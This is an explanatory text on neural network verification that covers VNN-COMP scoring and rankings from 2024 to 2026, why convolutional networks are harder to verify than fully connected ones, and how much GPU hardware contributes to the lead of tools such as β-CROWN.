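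Earlier editions also awarded a bonus for speed, but it was gone by 2024 and has not returned. The results tables still have a column for the fastest answers, with a 0 in every row. A tool that needs 100 seconds for an instance now gets the same score as one that needs one second, as long as both stay within the time limit. This helps slower tools, and the scores no longer reflect differences in speed within the limit.

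VNN-COMP has had a regular and an extended track since 2024. In that year's competition, NeuralSAT reported its counterexamples in a slightly different format from the one in the rules. The scoring program treated them as wrong answers, so NeuralSAT finished last of eight tools with 0 points. When the organisers corrected for the format, its score rose to 1,113.1 and it moved up to second place. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, had the same problem, and its score rose from 251.7 to 439.5.

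As remedies, Brix and colleagues planned to describe the format in more detail, run the scoring program when teams submit their tools, and stop penalizing files that the program cannot read. Invalid counterexamples could still ruin a verifier's score in 2026. Agate, a new verifier which its developer describes as an early implementation, had 955 answers judged incorrect and a final score of 0. The developer attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

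The main change in 2026 was version 2.0 of VNN-LIB. The first version had no precise grammar and no standard program for reading it, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different files. It also could not express properties involving several networks, such as two networks giving nearly the same output. All regular benchmarks came in both versions, but four of the six extended benchmarks existed only in the new one. The organisers also made the check of counterexamples stricter and published their evaluation software, so teams can now test their scripts on their own servers first. They say they published it because of the cost of running ever more tools and benchmarks on AWS.

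### Where the CPU entries finished

The table lists every tool that ran on the CPU machine from 2024, the first year with two tracks, to 2026. For 2024, brackets show the place after the correction for NeuralSAT and CORA.

| Tool | 2024 (8 tools) | 2025 (7 tools) | 2026 (13 tools) | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 2nd (3rd) | 3rd | on a GPU machine | for ReLU networks |
| Marabou | 3rd (4th) | not ranked | not ranked | yes |
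| nnenum | 4th (5th) | 6th | 11th | for ReLU networks |
| NNV | 5th (6th) | on a GPU machine | on a GPU machine | only in exact mode |
| SobolBox | – | 7th | 12th | no |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 9th | no |

α-β-CROWN won in all three years. In 2024 it had the full 1,200 points, which means that no tool beat it on any of the 12 regular benchmarks. PyRAT followed with 1,000.8, Marabou with 751.0, nnenum with 572.5 and NNV with 530.0. In the extended track, PyRAT came second with 398.5 points and nnenum third with 72.2, far behind the winner's 900.

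Kaulen and colleagues also considered another way of scoring the 2025 competition, which swaps nnenum and NNV in the ranking. PyRAT was the only CPU entry in the top half that year.

In 2026, PyRAT came third again, this time on a GPU machine, with 1,813.6 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and one of them, Stanley Bak, also developed nnenum. On the CPU machine, SuperSimple scored 665.3, nnenum 489.3 and SobolBox 450.8. nnenum was the only complete verifier on that machine, and none of the three appears in the extended ranking.

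nnenum's decline from fourth to eleventh place has several causes. All 12 regular benchmarks of 2024 returned in 2026, one of them in a new version. On these, nnenum's score fell from 572.5 to 420.3. Most of the loss came from the new version of an image-generation benchmark and from the sentence classifiers, where the organisers judged 54 of its answers incorrect. The 12 benchmarks added since 2024 could have brought up to 1,200 more points, but nnenum earned only 69 on them.

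The organisers judged 58 of nnenum's answers incorrect, including both false verdicts and missing counterexamples. If these answers had counted as "unknown", nnenum would have scored about 617 points and still placed eleventh. It was hurt more by the number of benchmarks on which it scored nothing.

### What earns a high place

The number of benchmarks a verifier takes part in affects its rank more than the number of instances it solves. In 2024, Marabou solved 1,394 instances and nnenum solved 1,398, but Marabou finished well ahead because it took part in 12 benchmarks and nnenum in nine.

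The same effect separated two GPU entries in 2026.

| Tool | Benchmarks | Instances solved | Average score per benchmark | Total | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 19 | 1,991 | 60 | 1,149.5 | 5th |
| Bright | 11 | 2,048 | 91 | 1,000.5 | 7th |

Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. It performed nearly as well as the best tools on these, so someone verifying such a network might prefer it to NNV. The ranking places NNV above Bright because an unsupported benchmark counts the same as one on which the tool fails every instance.

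Tuning also affects the ranking. Most teams adapt their tools to the benchmarks to some extent. NNV's developers choose a starting method for each benchmark, and the α-β-CROWN team maintains a separate competition version but recommends the main version for everything except reproducing competition results. NeuralSAT's developers don't tune their tool, which came fourth in 2026. Nobody has run the other tools with default settings on the same instances, so a user can't tell how much of a tool's score depends on tuning.

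A third way to earn points is to search for counterexamples. The table compares how many sat and unsat answers four tools gave on the regular 2026 instances.

| Tool | Sat | Unsat | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1st |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 9th |
| nnenum | 695 | 683 | 11th |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 12th |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs. nnenum proved more properties than SuperSimple but finished two places lower, partly because it took part in 13 benchmarks and SuperSimple in 17. SuperSimple also earned about 40 points from counterexamples alone on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two benchmarks with large image classifiers.

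SobolBox reports unsat without proving it. The tool runs the network on evenly spread sample inputs, refines the most extreme results with numerical optimisation, and reports unsat if the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited SobolBox with 204 correct unsat answers and judged only two of its answers, sat or unsat, incorrect. Even if both were false unsat answers, 99% of its unsat answers would have been correct, well above the 94% at which guessing starts to raise a tool's expected score. On two benchmarks, it got the full 100 points this way, as many as the tools that had proved the same properties.

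SobolBox lost all its points on the image-generation benchmark, which has only 21 instances, because of the two incorrect answers. Without them, it would have scored 95 for its 19 correct answers there, enough to overtake nnenum.

### SuperSimple as a yardstick

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal verifier by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University. Kaulen entered it to find out how many instances a non-expert could solve with simple methods and modest hardware, and which benchmarks have become too easy to show which verifiers are good.

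It works in three steps:

1. It looks for a counterexample with projected gradient descent (PGD). This method repeatedly moves an input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and returns the input to the allowed set whenever it leaves it.
2. If that fails, it computes a bound with CROWN.
3. If the bound is too weak, it tries α-CROWN. If this doesn't prove the property either, SuperSimple answers "unknown".

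SuperSimple never splits cases. On the small network, it would prove y ≤ 3.5, because CROWN's bound is 3. It would refute y ≤ 1.9, because PGD reaches an input with y = 2 from any starting point where at least one neuron is active. For y ≤ 2.5, it would return "unknown". α-CROWN doesn't help there, because both output weights are positive, so the upper bound has no α to adjust.

In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple settled 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%. More than half of those came from one benchmark, the sentence classifiers, where it settled 823 of 1,080 instances. It settled 32% of the instances in the other 23 benchmarks combined.

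How proposers select instances also affects the share that simple methods can settle. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks, the α-β-CROWN team removed instances that the basic CROWN method can prove, as Brix and colleagues describe. SuperSimple proved no property in any of the three. It would probably have done better without this selection, and its gap to the leading tools would look smaller.

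At the other extreme, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 instances of a malware-detection benchmark. Such a benchmark hardly distinguishes between modern verifiers, but it still adds up to 100 points to the score of every tool that can read its files. On some realistic networks, then, an incomplete method on a CPU gives nearly as many answers as the competition's winner.

The organisers judged 14 of SuperSimple's answers incorrect, all on a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, and it lost its points on that benchmark. If those answers had counted as "unknown", it would have scored about 730 in total and still placed ninth.

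### What the organisers plan to change

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists four changes the organisers want that would affect what a rank means: less tuning, a mode in which tools process instances in batches, benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year, and more rigorous soundness tests. Brix and colleagues had already listed all four in 2024, but these ideas have not yet led to new rules.

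Next year's competition is to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 and its standard command line. The organisers will also explore judging tools against the correct answer when it is known in advance, instead of waiting for another tool to find a counterexample. In the longer term, they aim to require proofs for unsat answers. SobolBox could then no longer earn points for its unsat answers, and verifiers such as nnenum would have to record why each case contains no violation.

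## Why do results differ between fully connected and convolutional networks?

A convolution is a linear operation, so verifying a convolutional ReLU network is the same kind of mathematical problem as verifying a fully connected one. Results still differ, mainly because the convolutional networks in benchmarks tend to have more inputs and neurons, and because some tools can't read their files. The networks also differ in depth and training from one benchmark to another. Convolutional networks are usually harder to verify, but the order can reverse. In experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, MIPVerify took 312 seconds per image on a fully connected network with 500 ReLUs, but 46 seconds on a convolutional one with 48,064.

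### The number of inputs

The number of inputs depends on the data, not the layer type. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while an MNIST classifier has 784 whether its layers are fully connected or convolutional. Comparing ACAS Xu with a convolutional image classifier therefore changes at least the number of inputs and the layer type.

The number of inputs may matter even when all networks are fully connected. In the Venus paper's experiments, the plain MILP verifier NSVerify solved nearly all the image instances but few of the ACAS Xu ones, while Marabou did the reverse.

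Verifiers that split the input set scale worst with the number of inputs. Halving every input range once produces 32 boxes for five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for 784. Exact set propagation also scales poorly, because the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. MILP solvers and verifiers that split ReLUs avoid this particular growth because they branch on neurons.

Bunel and colleagues compared both kinds of splitting on fully connected and convolutional networks. They kept the convolutional networks relatively small and varied ε on the same network, whereas earlier test sets mostly fixed ε and varied the network. This produces easy and hard instances without slow LPs, so the results depend more on the splitting rule and less on LP time. They also built synthetic networks, called TwinStream, to study how bounding and splitting interact.

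Input splitting, as in BaBSB, did very well on small problems with few inputs. Earlier methods often failed on convolutional networks with many inputs. On these networks, BaBSR, which splits ReLUs, chose more effective ReLUs to split than Reluplex or Neurify did.

Bunel and colleagues give two reasons why input splitting is inadequate for large networks. First, the time BaBSB needs to choose a split grows at least linearly with the number of inputs. Second, inputs make up only a small part of everything a verifier could split on. The second reason can't explain the contrast with ACAS Xu, where input splitting works well even though each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, so inputs are under 2% of the possible splits. In a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, inputs are 14%. The number of boxes explains the contrast more convincingly.

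### Neurons, weights and memory

A convolutional layer can have far more neurons than weights. For example, a layer that applies 32 filters of size 3×3 to a 32×32 colour image, with a border of zeros so that the output is also 32×32, has 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 neurons. Each filter has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and one bias, so the 32 filters have 896 parameters in total. The table compares this layer with a fully connected one on the same image and with a second convolutional layer of the same kind.

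| Layer | Neurons | Weights and biases | Entries in the dense matrix | Memory for the dense matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 256 neurons | 256 | 786,688 | 786,432 | 6.3 MB |
| First convolutional layer | 32,768 | 896 | 100,663,296 | 805 MB |
| Second convolutional layer | 32,768 | 9,248 | 1,073,741,824 | 8.6 GB |

The memory figures assume double precision. Fewer than 1% of the entries in either convolutional matrix can be nonzero, so a verifier can avoid most of this memory use by storing only those entries or by applying the filters directly. A tool that builds the full matrix for the second layer would exceed the 3 GB memory limit in König and colleagues' study before computing any bounds.

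Star sets can run into the same memory problem even if the tool never builds the matrix. If every colour value can change, the basis images of one star after the first convolutional layer take as much memory as that layer's dense matrix, and four such stars exceed 3 GB. This may be one reason nnenum ran out of memory on CIFAR-10 far more often than any other tool in that study.

LP and MILP solvers normally store only nonzero entries, so the dense matrix affects them less. Instead, they slow down as the number of neurons grows. In Bunel and colleagues' measurements, solving an LP took about twelve times as long on a network with four times as many neurons.

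### Unstable neurons and training

For MILP, SMT and ReLU splitting, verification time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons. Training can change the number of unstable neurons without changing the architecture. For example, MIPVerify took almost 40 times as long on a small convolutional network after adversarial training as after certified training.

The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully predict the running time either. Of the two networks from the start of this section, the fully connected one had 298 unstable neurons and the convolutional one had 312. Both had certified training, but the fully connected network took almost seven times as long to verify. Running time also depends on how much each unstable neuron loosens the bound and on how far the property is from failing.

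A newer experiment in *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of training with a different kind of perturbation. It checks whether a classifier's answer stays the same when an attacker may change a few pixels to any allowed value. This is called l0 robustness, because the l0 "norm" of a change is the number of pixels it affects. In the l∞ robustness discussed so far, every pixel may change, but only by up to ε. FocusBranch is a branch-and-bound verifier that divides the problem according to which pixels change and computes its bounds on GPUs.

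Two of the fully connected MNIST networks tested with FocusBranch have 1,000 neurons each, and one is a version of the other retrained with a form of certified training against l0 changes. Among correctly classified images with no known counterexample, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 (87%) on the retrained network and 47 of 68 (69%) on the original when up to five pixels could change. With six pixels, the rates were 48% and 22%.

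### Depth

Verifiers that rely on relaxations, including LP-based methods, linear bound propagation and MILP, do worse on deeper networks. Loose bounds in one layer loosen those in the next, as with the neuron with input 2.5 − y in the small example, so errors can grow across more layers in a deeper network.

The effect of depth varies between experiments. In the experiments with ABONN, the level-by-level baseline solved 85% of the problems on an MNIST network with two layers and 57% on one with four. Deng and colleagues tested three fully connected MNIST networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer and found that depth hardly affected the share of images verified. The table shows their results for six changed pixels.

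| Hidden layers | Neurons | Candidate images | Verified | Average time per verified image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 46 | 63% | 54 s |
| 4 | 1,024 | 68 | 56% | 91 s |
| 6 | 1,536 | 66 | 64% | 193 s |

The average time rose with depth, but the share of verified images did not fall steadily. All three networks received certified training against l0 changes, which may have kept the bounds tight in the deeper networks. The deeper networks also have more neurons, so the longer times could come from either depth or neuron count.

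### Sparsity and weight sharing

Sparsity means that each neuron depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer. It saves time and memory for verifiers that use it, but makes some splits less effective. In the first convolutional layer from the table, each colour value affects at most 9 positions per filter, or 288 of the 32,768 neurons. Splitting that value's range in half therefore leaves over 99% of the layer's bounds unchanged. In a fully connected layer, the same split can tighten the bounds of every neuron.

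ReLU splits can have a similar weakness. A neuron in a sparse layer influences few neurons in the next layer, so fixing its state may tighten the output bound only slightly. This is consistent with BaBSR's rule of initially avoiding splits in the sparsest convolutional layer.

For l0 robustness, sparsity also makes the bounds looser. A neuron with a 3×3 filter takes nine pixels as input. If five pixels can change, all five may be among those nine, and if the weights are of similar size, the neuron can move through more than half of its range. A fully connected neuron on the same image takes 1,024 pixels as input, so five of them cover about 0.5% of its range. Under an l∞ perturbation, both neurons can move through the same share of their range, because every pixel moves by the same small amount.

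FocusBranch can save work by specifying only some of the changed pixels and leaving the others free, so that one successful proof covers many combinations. On the convolutional networks, it almost always had to specify them all. Deng and colleagues explain that when weights are sparse, a few pixels account for most of the influence on a neuron, and a free pixel can be placed where it has the most influence.

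CoVerD+top-t-GP, an earlier l0 verifier, always specifies every changed pixel or a set containing them all. With parallel processing turned off for both tools, FocusBranch was 5.5 times as fast as CoVerD+top-t-GP on fully connected networks, on the instances that both verified. On convolutional networks, it was only 1.1 times as fast, and it verified 140 instances while CoVerD+top-t-GP verified 155. FocusBranch's new splitting method therefore helped almost exclusively on fully connected networks.

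Weight sharing in a convolutional network doesn't reduce the number of cases a verifier may have to check. Two neurons with the same filter see different parts of the image, so one can be active while the other is inactive. For example, let a filter with weights (1, 1) compute x₁ + x₂ at one position and x₃ + x₄ at another, where every input lies between −1 and 1. All four on/off patterns can occur, as they could with separate weights. Sharing does make the network file smaller, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a convolutional network is to verify.

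### A MILP solver that verified no convolutional instance

Deng and colleagues' comparison with plain MILP shows the sharpest contrast between the two architectures. They combined Tjeng and colleagues' encoding of the network with a limit on the number of changed pixels and solved the resulting problem with Gurobi. The table adds up the results for three to six changed pixels, except for two of the convolutional networks, which they tested only with three.

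| Method | Fully connected: verified of 1,817 candidates | Convolutional: verified of 1,372 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| MILP | 1,245 | 0 |
| FocusBranch | 1,599 | 1,200 |

FocusBranch verified 88% of the candidates in the fully connected group and 87% in the convolutional group. Most of the convolutional candidates were therefore verifiable, at least for a tool with four GPUs.

But the experiment doesn't show that convolution caused the MILP solver to fail, because the two groups of networks also differ in size and training. The convolutional networks are all larger, with 3,604 to 34,688 neurons, compared with 384 to 1,536 in the fully connected ones. Five of the six fully connected networks also had certified training against l0 changes, while none of the convolutional ones did.

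FocusBranch's use of MILP suggests that the number of inputs that can change is an important part of the explanation. If FocusBranch can't prove a case in which all the changed pixels are specified, it passes that case to Gurobi. It did so at least once for 54 of the 1,200 convolutional instances it verified, so Gurobi could solve convolutional problems in which only three to six known pixels varied.

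In the example layer, five known pixels can affect at most 5 × 288 = 1,440 of the 32,768 neurons, and all the others keep a fixed value. If the five pixels can be anywhere, the bounds have to allow for every choice, so any neuron in the layer may be unstable.

These results are for l0 robustness, so they are weak evidence of how MILP would perform on l∞ instances, where MIPVerify did verify convolutional networks with few unstable neurons.

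### Networks a tool cannot read

Some convolutional networks remain unsolved because a tool can't process the file. This can happen with any algorithm, since it depends on which layers and formats the tool's developers have implemented. In König and colleagues' study, the five CPU tools probably all failed on the same 14 of the 25 CIFAR-10 ReLU networks. Most of the errors concerned the network's structure or had no stated cause.

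Many instances from those networks were solvable. BaDNB, a GPU verifier based on Bunel and colleagues' framework, solved 2,332 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances. If the CPU tools all failed on the same networks, more than 1,100 of those solved instances came from networks that no CPU tool could process.

On MNIST, BaDNB returned errors for 1,312 of the 2,500 instances and solved the other 1,188. It solved 48% of the instances, the lowest share of the three GPU tools, although it never ran out of time or memory. A tool can therefore have a low total because it cannot read many of the instances, even if it solves all those it can read.

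Competition scores also don't distinguish networks a tool couldn't read from networks it read but couldn't solve. The table shows which of eight benchmarks each of three tools entered in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues. CORA is the name of both a tool and a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Type of network | nnenum (CPU) | PyRAT (CPU) | CORA (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | entered | entered | entered |
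| safeNLP | fully connected | entered | entered | entered |
| CORA | fully connected | entered | entered | entered |
| SAT ReLU | fully connected | entered | entered | not entered |
| Collins RUL | convolutional | entered | entered | entered |
| Metaroom | convolutional | entered | entered | not entered |
| CIFAR-100 | convolutional | not entered | entered | entered |
| TinyImageNet | convolutional | not entered | entered | entered |

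nnenum entered all four fully connected benchmarks but only two of the four convolutional ones. Its zero on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet says nothing about how its algorithm would have performed there. Convolution alone can't be the reason it stayed out, because it entered Collins RUL, Metaroom and a benchmark with the large convolutional network VGGNet-16. A possible reason is residual connections, which are common in large image classifiers and which nnenum's developers listed as a partly supported feature in 2026.

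CORA entered the two benchmarks that nnenum left out, but not Metaroom. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists the GPU tool ACT as entering CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but not Collins RUL or Metaroom. PyRAT entered every benchmark in 2025 on the CPU machine, so a CPU tool can at least attempt all of these networks, though entering a benchmark doesn't mean solving much of it.

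### Why MNIST against CIFAR-10 is not a test of architecture

König and colleagues group their networks by dataset, activation function and max pooling, not by whether the layers are fully connected or convolutional, so their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results can't be used to compare the two architectures directly. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many input values as an MNIST image, and the CPU tools could read fewer of the CIFAR-10 networks.

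Among the ReLU instances that at least one CPU tool settled, the share that were sat, meaning a counterexample exists, also differed, at 9% for MNIST and 97% for CIFAR-10. A tool that finds many counterexamples, such as Neurify, can therefore rank higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST for reasons unrelated to convolution.

Results can differ greatly between datasets even when the size and type of the network stay the same. Deng and colleagues tested convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same 28×28 greyscale format. The table shows the share of candidate images that FocusBranch verified.

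| Neurons | Dataset | Five changed pixels | Six changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,604 | MNIST | 95% | 77% |
| 3,604 | MNIST | 100% | 89% |
| 3,604 | Fashion-MNIST | 69% | 40% |
| 4,504 | MNIST | 95% | 60% |
| 4,504 | Fashion-MNIST | 59% | 9% |

With six changed pixels, the rate for the larger networks is 60% on MNIST but 9% on Fashion-MNIST, although the networks have the same number of inputs and neurons. The rates in the first two rows also differ, although those networks share a dataset and have the same number of neurons. Differences in training could explain part of both gaps.

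König and colleagues analysed the 2022 competition results by architecture. On fully connected networks, nnenum solved about 95% of the instances that at least one CPU tool solved, and Marabou solved about 93%. On convolutional and residual networks, the shares were 34% for nnenum and 51% for Marabou. The larger drop for nnenum would be consistent with the memory use of star sets. But the two categories consist of different benchmarks, and the analysis doesn't control for the number of inputs, the number of unstable neurons or the training method. A tool's share also falls when it can't read a network. The drop of 61 percentage points for nnenum therefore includes all of these effects.

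## How much of the lead of GPU tools comes from the hardware?

On small networks, the lead of GPU tools over older CPU tools comes mostly from better algorithms. In tests by Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN settled 96 of 100 properties of a small convolutional network on a single CPU core and 97 on a GPU. An older verifier that bounds cases with an LP solver settled 64. The GPU mainly speeds up the same search, by a factor of about eight in the cleanest comparison. This speedup matters more when time limits are short, as in VNN-COMP, and is probably larger for bigger networks.

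### Why bound propagation suits a GPU

All cases in a branch-and-bound search share the same network's weight matrices and differ only in how the verifier relaxes each neuron. A backward pass can therefore bound many cases at once by stacking their coefficients as the rows of one matrix.

Take the cases z₁ ≤ 0 and z₁ ≥ 0 of the small network. After the ReLU step, y is at most z₂/2 + 1 in one case and z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 in the other. With semicolons between rows, a single product with the first layer's weights expresses both in terms of the inputs:

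[0, ½; 1, ½] · [1, 1; 1, −1] = [½, −½; 3/2, ½].

This gives y ≤ x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2 for z₁ ≤ 0, and y ≤ 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1 ≤ 3 for z₁ ≥ 0. With a thousand cases, the left-hand matrix would have a thousand rows, and the GPU would apply the same operations to each row.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, call this batch splitting. GPU memory limits batch size. On a 24 GB card, Wang and colleagues processed 1,024 cases at a time for small CIFAR-10 networks, but only eight for a residual network.

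The simplex method is much harder to run on a GPU. Each pivot depends on the result of the previous one, and two LPs that differ in a single split may need different pivots. Clause learning has a similar problem, because each forced value can force others and every conflict sends the solver back to a different point. In star-set enumeration, each set has its own constraints and needs its own LPs. These methods suit CPU cores, which can work independently.

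The difficulty is specific to these procedures, so a verifier from the same family can still use a GPU for other work. CORA propagates zonotopes in batches on a GPU, which is possible because bounding a zonotope requires no LP. A GPU can even solve the LP relaxation with a different method. BDD+, a technique by Bunel and others, breaks the LP into one simple problem per layer and improves the result over hundreds of iterations. With BaBSR's splitting rule, it averaged 808 seconds per property on the small network from the start of this comparison, compared with 2,368 seconds for an LP solver on a CPU.

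### The same verifier on both kinds of hardware

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs each. Each network had 100 properties, with a one-hour limit per property. The table shows average times and the share of properties that timed out. β-CROWN and BaDNB use filtered smart branching, and MIPplanet is a MILP solver adapted for verification.

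| Verifier | Hardware | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | CPU | 2,850 s, 68% | 2,418 s, 46% | 2,302 s, 40% |
| BaBSR with LP solver | CPU | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| β-CROWN | 1 CPU core | 249 s, 4% | 178 s, 4% | 47 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN | 16 CPU cores | 223 s, 4% | 172 s, 4% | 44 s, 0% |
| BaDNB | GPU | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 11 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 6 s, 0% |

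On one core, β-CROWN was between 9 and 58 times as fast as BaBSR. The better splitting rule probably explains only a small part of this gain, since β-CROWN with BaBSR's rule on a GPU timed out on only 6% of the Base properties. β-CROWN on one core was also faster than BaDNB on a GPU for Base and almost as fast for Wide. The figures for the other verifiers come from their developers, who used different machines.

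Deep gives the cleanest measure of the hardware's effect because β-CROWN did the same amount of search on every machine. It examined 41 cases per property on average and never timed out. The GPU was 8.3 times as fast as one CPU core.

On Base, the average time on the CPU is only 2.1 times that on the GPU, but the gap is much larger without timeouts. If each timeout counts as a full hour, timeouts account for 144 of the 249 seconds in the CPU average and 108 of the 118 seconds in the GPU average. The properties that β-CROWN settled would then have taken an average of about 110 seconds on one core and 10.5 seconds on the GPU.

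The GPU examined 56 times as many cases per second as the CPU on Base and 97 times as many on Wide, but it settled only one more property on Base and two more on Wide. A search tree can double in size with every level, so examining 64 times as many cases may deepen the search by only six levels.

A tenfold difference in speed changes few results when the limit is an hour per property, but it can change many when the limit is shorter. β-CROWN settled over 90% of the properties within ten seconds on the GPU. A machine ten times slower could need up to 100 seconds for the same properties, but VNN-COMP allows only 20 seconds for a sentence-classification instance. Hardware may therefore affect competition rankings more than it affects results with a one-hour limit.

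Going from one core to 16 reduced the average time by only 3% to 11%. Wang and colleagues suspect that PyTorch, the software library they used, limits the gain from extra cores. A verifier written for many cores might narrow the gap to the GPU. All three networks are very small, and Wang and colleagues expect the GPU to help more on larger ones.

### Better bounds against larger batches

Xu and colleagues built Fast-and-Complete, a predecessor of β-CROWN. It adjusts the slopes α to tighten its bounds, but has no multipliers for the split constraints. To remain complete, it uses an LP solver to detect empty cases when it gets stuck.

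They turned off its two main components in turn to find out where its speed came from. The table shows each version's speedup over BaBSR with an LP solver. It groups the Base properties by how long BaBSR took to solve them.

| Version | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large batches, α not optimised | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| α optimised, one split at a time | 5.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
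| Both | 44.1 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 35.0 |

Batching alone gave no speed-up, because the bounds were too loose to close many cases. Once the bounds were tight, batching sped up the verifier by a further factor of two to nine. All three versions ran on a GPU, so the middle row still includes some benefit from the hardware.

Xu and colleagues also ran the full method without a GPU. On one core, it was much faster than BaBSR and about as fast as GNN-online, an LP-based verifier that uses a neural network on a GPU to choose its splits. It ran faster on eight cores than on one, but still far slower than on the GPU, especially on Wide and Deep.

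These measurements date from 2020 and 2021. Wang and colleagues, whose team shared several members with the earlier one, in effect repeated the CPU test with a newer algorithm and newer hardware, and found the same pattern. VNN-COMP tests current versions every year, but it runs each tool on only one type of machine, so its results can't separate the effect of the hardware from that of the algorithm. In 2025, Fukuda and colleagues ran α-β-CROWN on an eight-core machine for which they list no GPU, but they didn't repeat the run on a GPU for comparison. The factor of eight therefore applies to β-CROWN in 2021 and may not hold for current tools.

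### The total lead in a controlled study

König and colleagues compared five CPU tools with three GPU tools in 2024. The two groups differ in both algorithm and hardware, so the results show the combined lead from both. The table covers ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, with 2,500 instances per dataset. MN-BaB is a branch-and-bound verifier whose constraints can link several neurons.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST: solved | CIFAR-10: solved |
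|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |

On MNIST, β-CROWN timed out on two instances and VeriNet on 697, so β-CROWN's lead there reflects faster verification. The lead on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence of speed because the CPU tools could not process many of the networks at all.

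For networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, which tool solved more instances depended on the dataset. On MNIST, VeriNet solved 1,137 of 1,200 instances and β-CROWN solved 625. On CIFAR-10, β-CROWN solved 1,035 of 1,200 and VeriNet solved none.

### Equal time, equal cost or equal energy

König and colleagues objected to the 2021 competition's ranking of CPU and GPU tools together. They argued that GPU tools rely on massive parallelism and therefore need much more computing power than a tool on a single core. They also pointed out that a 32-core machine with a GPU costs about 1.4 times as much as a comparable one without.

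The competition accounts for the price difference by offering machines of equal cost. In 2026, a team that chose the A10G GPU got half the cores and half the memory of the CPU machine. When König and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 competition, they made no further adjustment for price because the machines cost about the same.

In its own experiments, the study reduced the GPU tools' time limit by a factor of 46.9, from an hour to about 77 seconds. This factor is the price of a GPU machine, $2.176 an hour, divided by that of a small CPU machine, $0.0464 an hour. It is much larger than the earlier figure of 1.4 because that figure compares two whole machines, while each CPU run in the study used a single core. A machine that costs 1.4 times as much as 32 cores costs about 45 times as much as one core.

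The shorter time limit hardly affected the GPU tools. β-CROWN's total on MNIST fell from 2,247 to 2,245, and BaDNB's on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,332 to 2,217. König and colleagues consider the comparison illustrative because it rests on many assumptions about prices and hardware, but it does show that the GPU tools' lead didn't depend on an hour of expensive computing time.

At equal cost, CPU tools still complemented GPU tools. Over all nine values of ε on MNIST, Marabou solved half as many instances as β-CROWN, but it had the largest marginal contribution of all eight tools. Someone who can run several verifiers may therefore gain more by adding Marabou to β-CROWN than by adding another GPU tool.

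A comparison at equal time shows which machine gives an answer first, regardless of price, which is useful to someone with a deadline and access to both. A comparison at equal cost shows how many answers a given budget buys, but the result depends on rental prices and on how much of the machine the user keeps busy.

β-CROWN took an average of 249 seconds per Base property on one core and 118 on the GPU. A 16-core machine could process 16 properties at once, averaging about one every 16 seconds if the cores don't slow each other down. The CPU could then finish a large batch first, even though the GPU finishes each property sooner. A GPU might also handle several properties at once, which would reduce or reverse this advantage. VNN-COMP measures performance on single instances, so a CPU tool benefits from its 64 cores only if it can divide one instance among them.

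A comparison at equal energy would measure answers per unit of electricity. Suppose the GPU machine draws four times as much power as the CPU machine. On Deep, where it was 8.3 times as fast, it would use about half the energy. On Base, where it was only 2.1 times as fast by average time, it would use almost twice as much. A real comparison would require power measurements.

### Where CPU methods keep up

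CPU entries sometimes performed comparably to GPU tools in the competition. PyRAT came third in 2025. In 2026, SuperSimple nearly matched the winner on malware detection, and SobolBox tied for first on two benchmarks, though without proofs.

Very small networks give a GPU little work in parallel. Agate uses the GPU except for very small models, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In their 2021 experiments on small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues used up to 80% of the time limit to tighten the neurons' bounds with a MILP solver on 16 CPU threads before starting branch and bound.

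The machine type also doesn't show how much a tool uses the GPU. NNV, for example, ran on a GPU machine in 2026 but uses the GPU only in its probabilistic mode.

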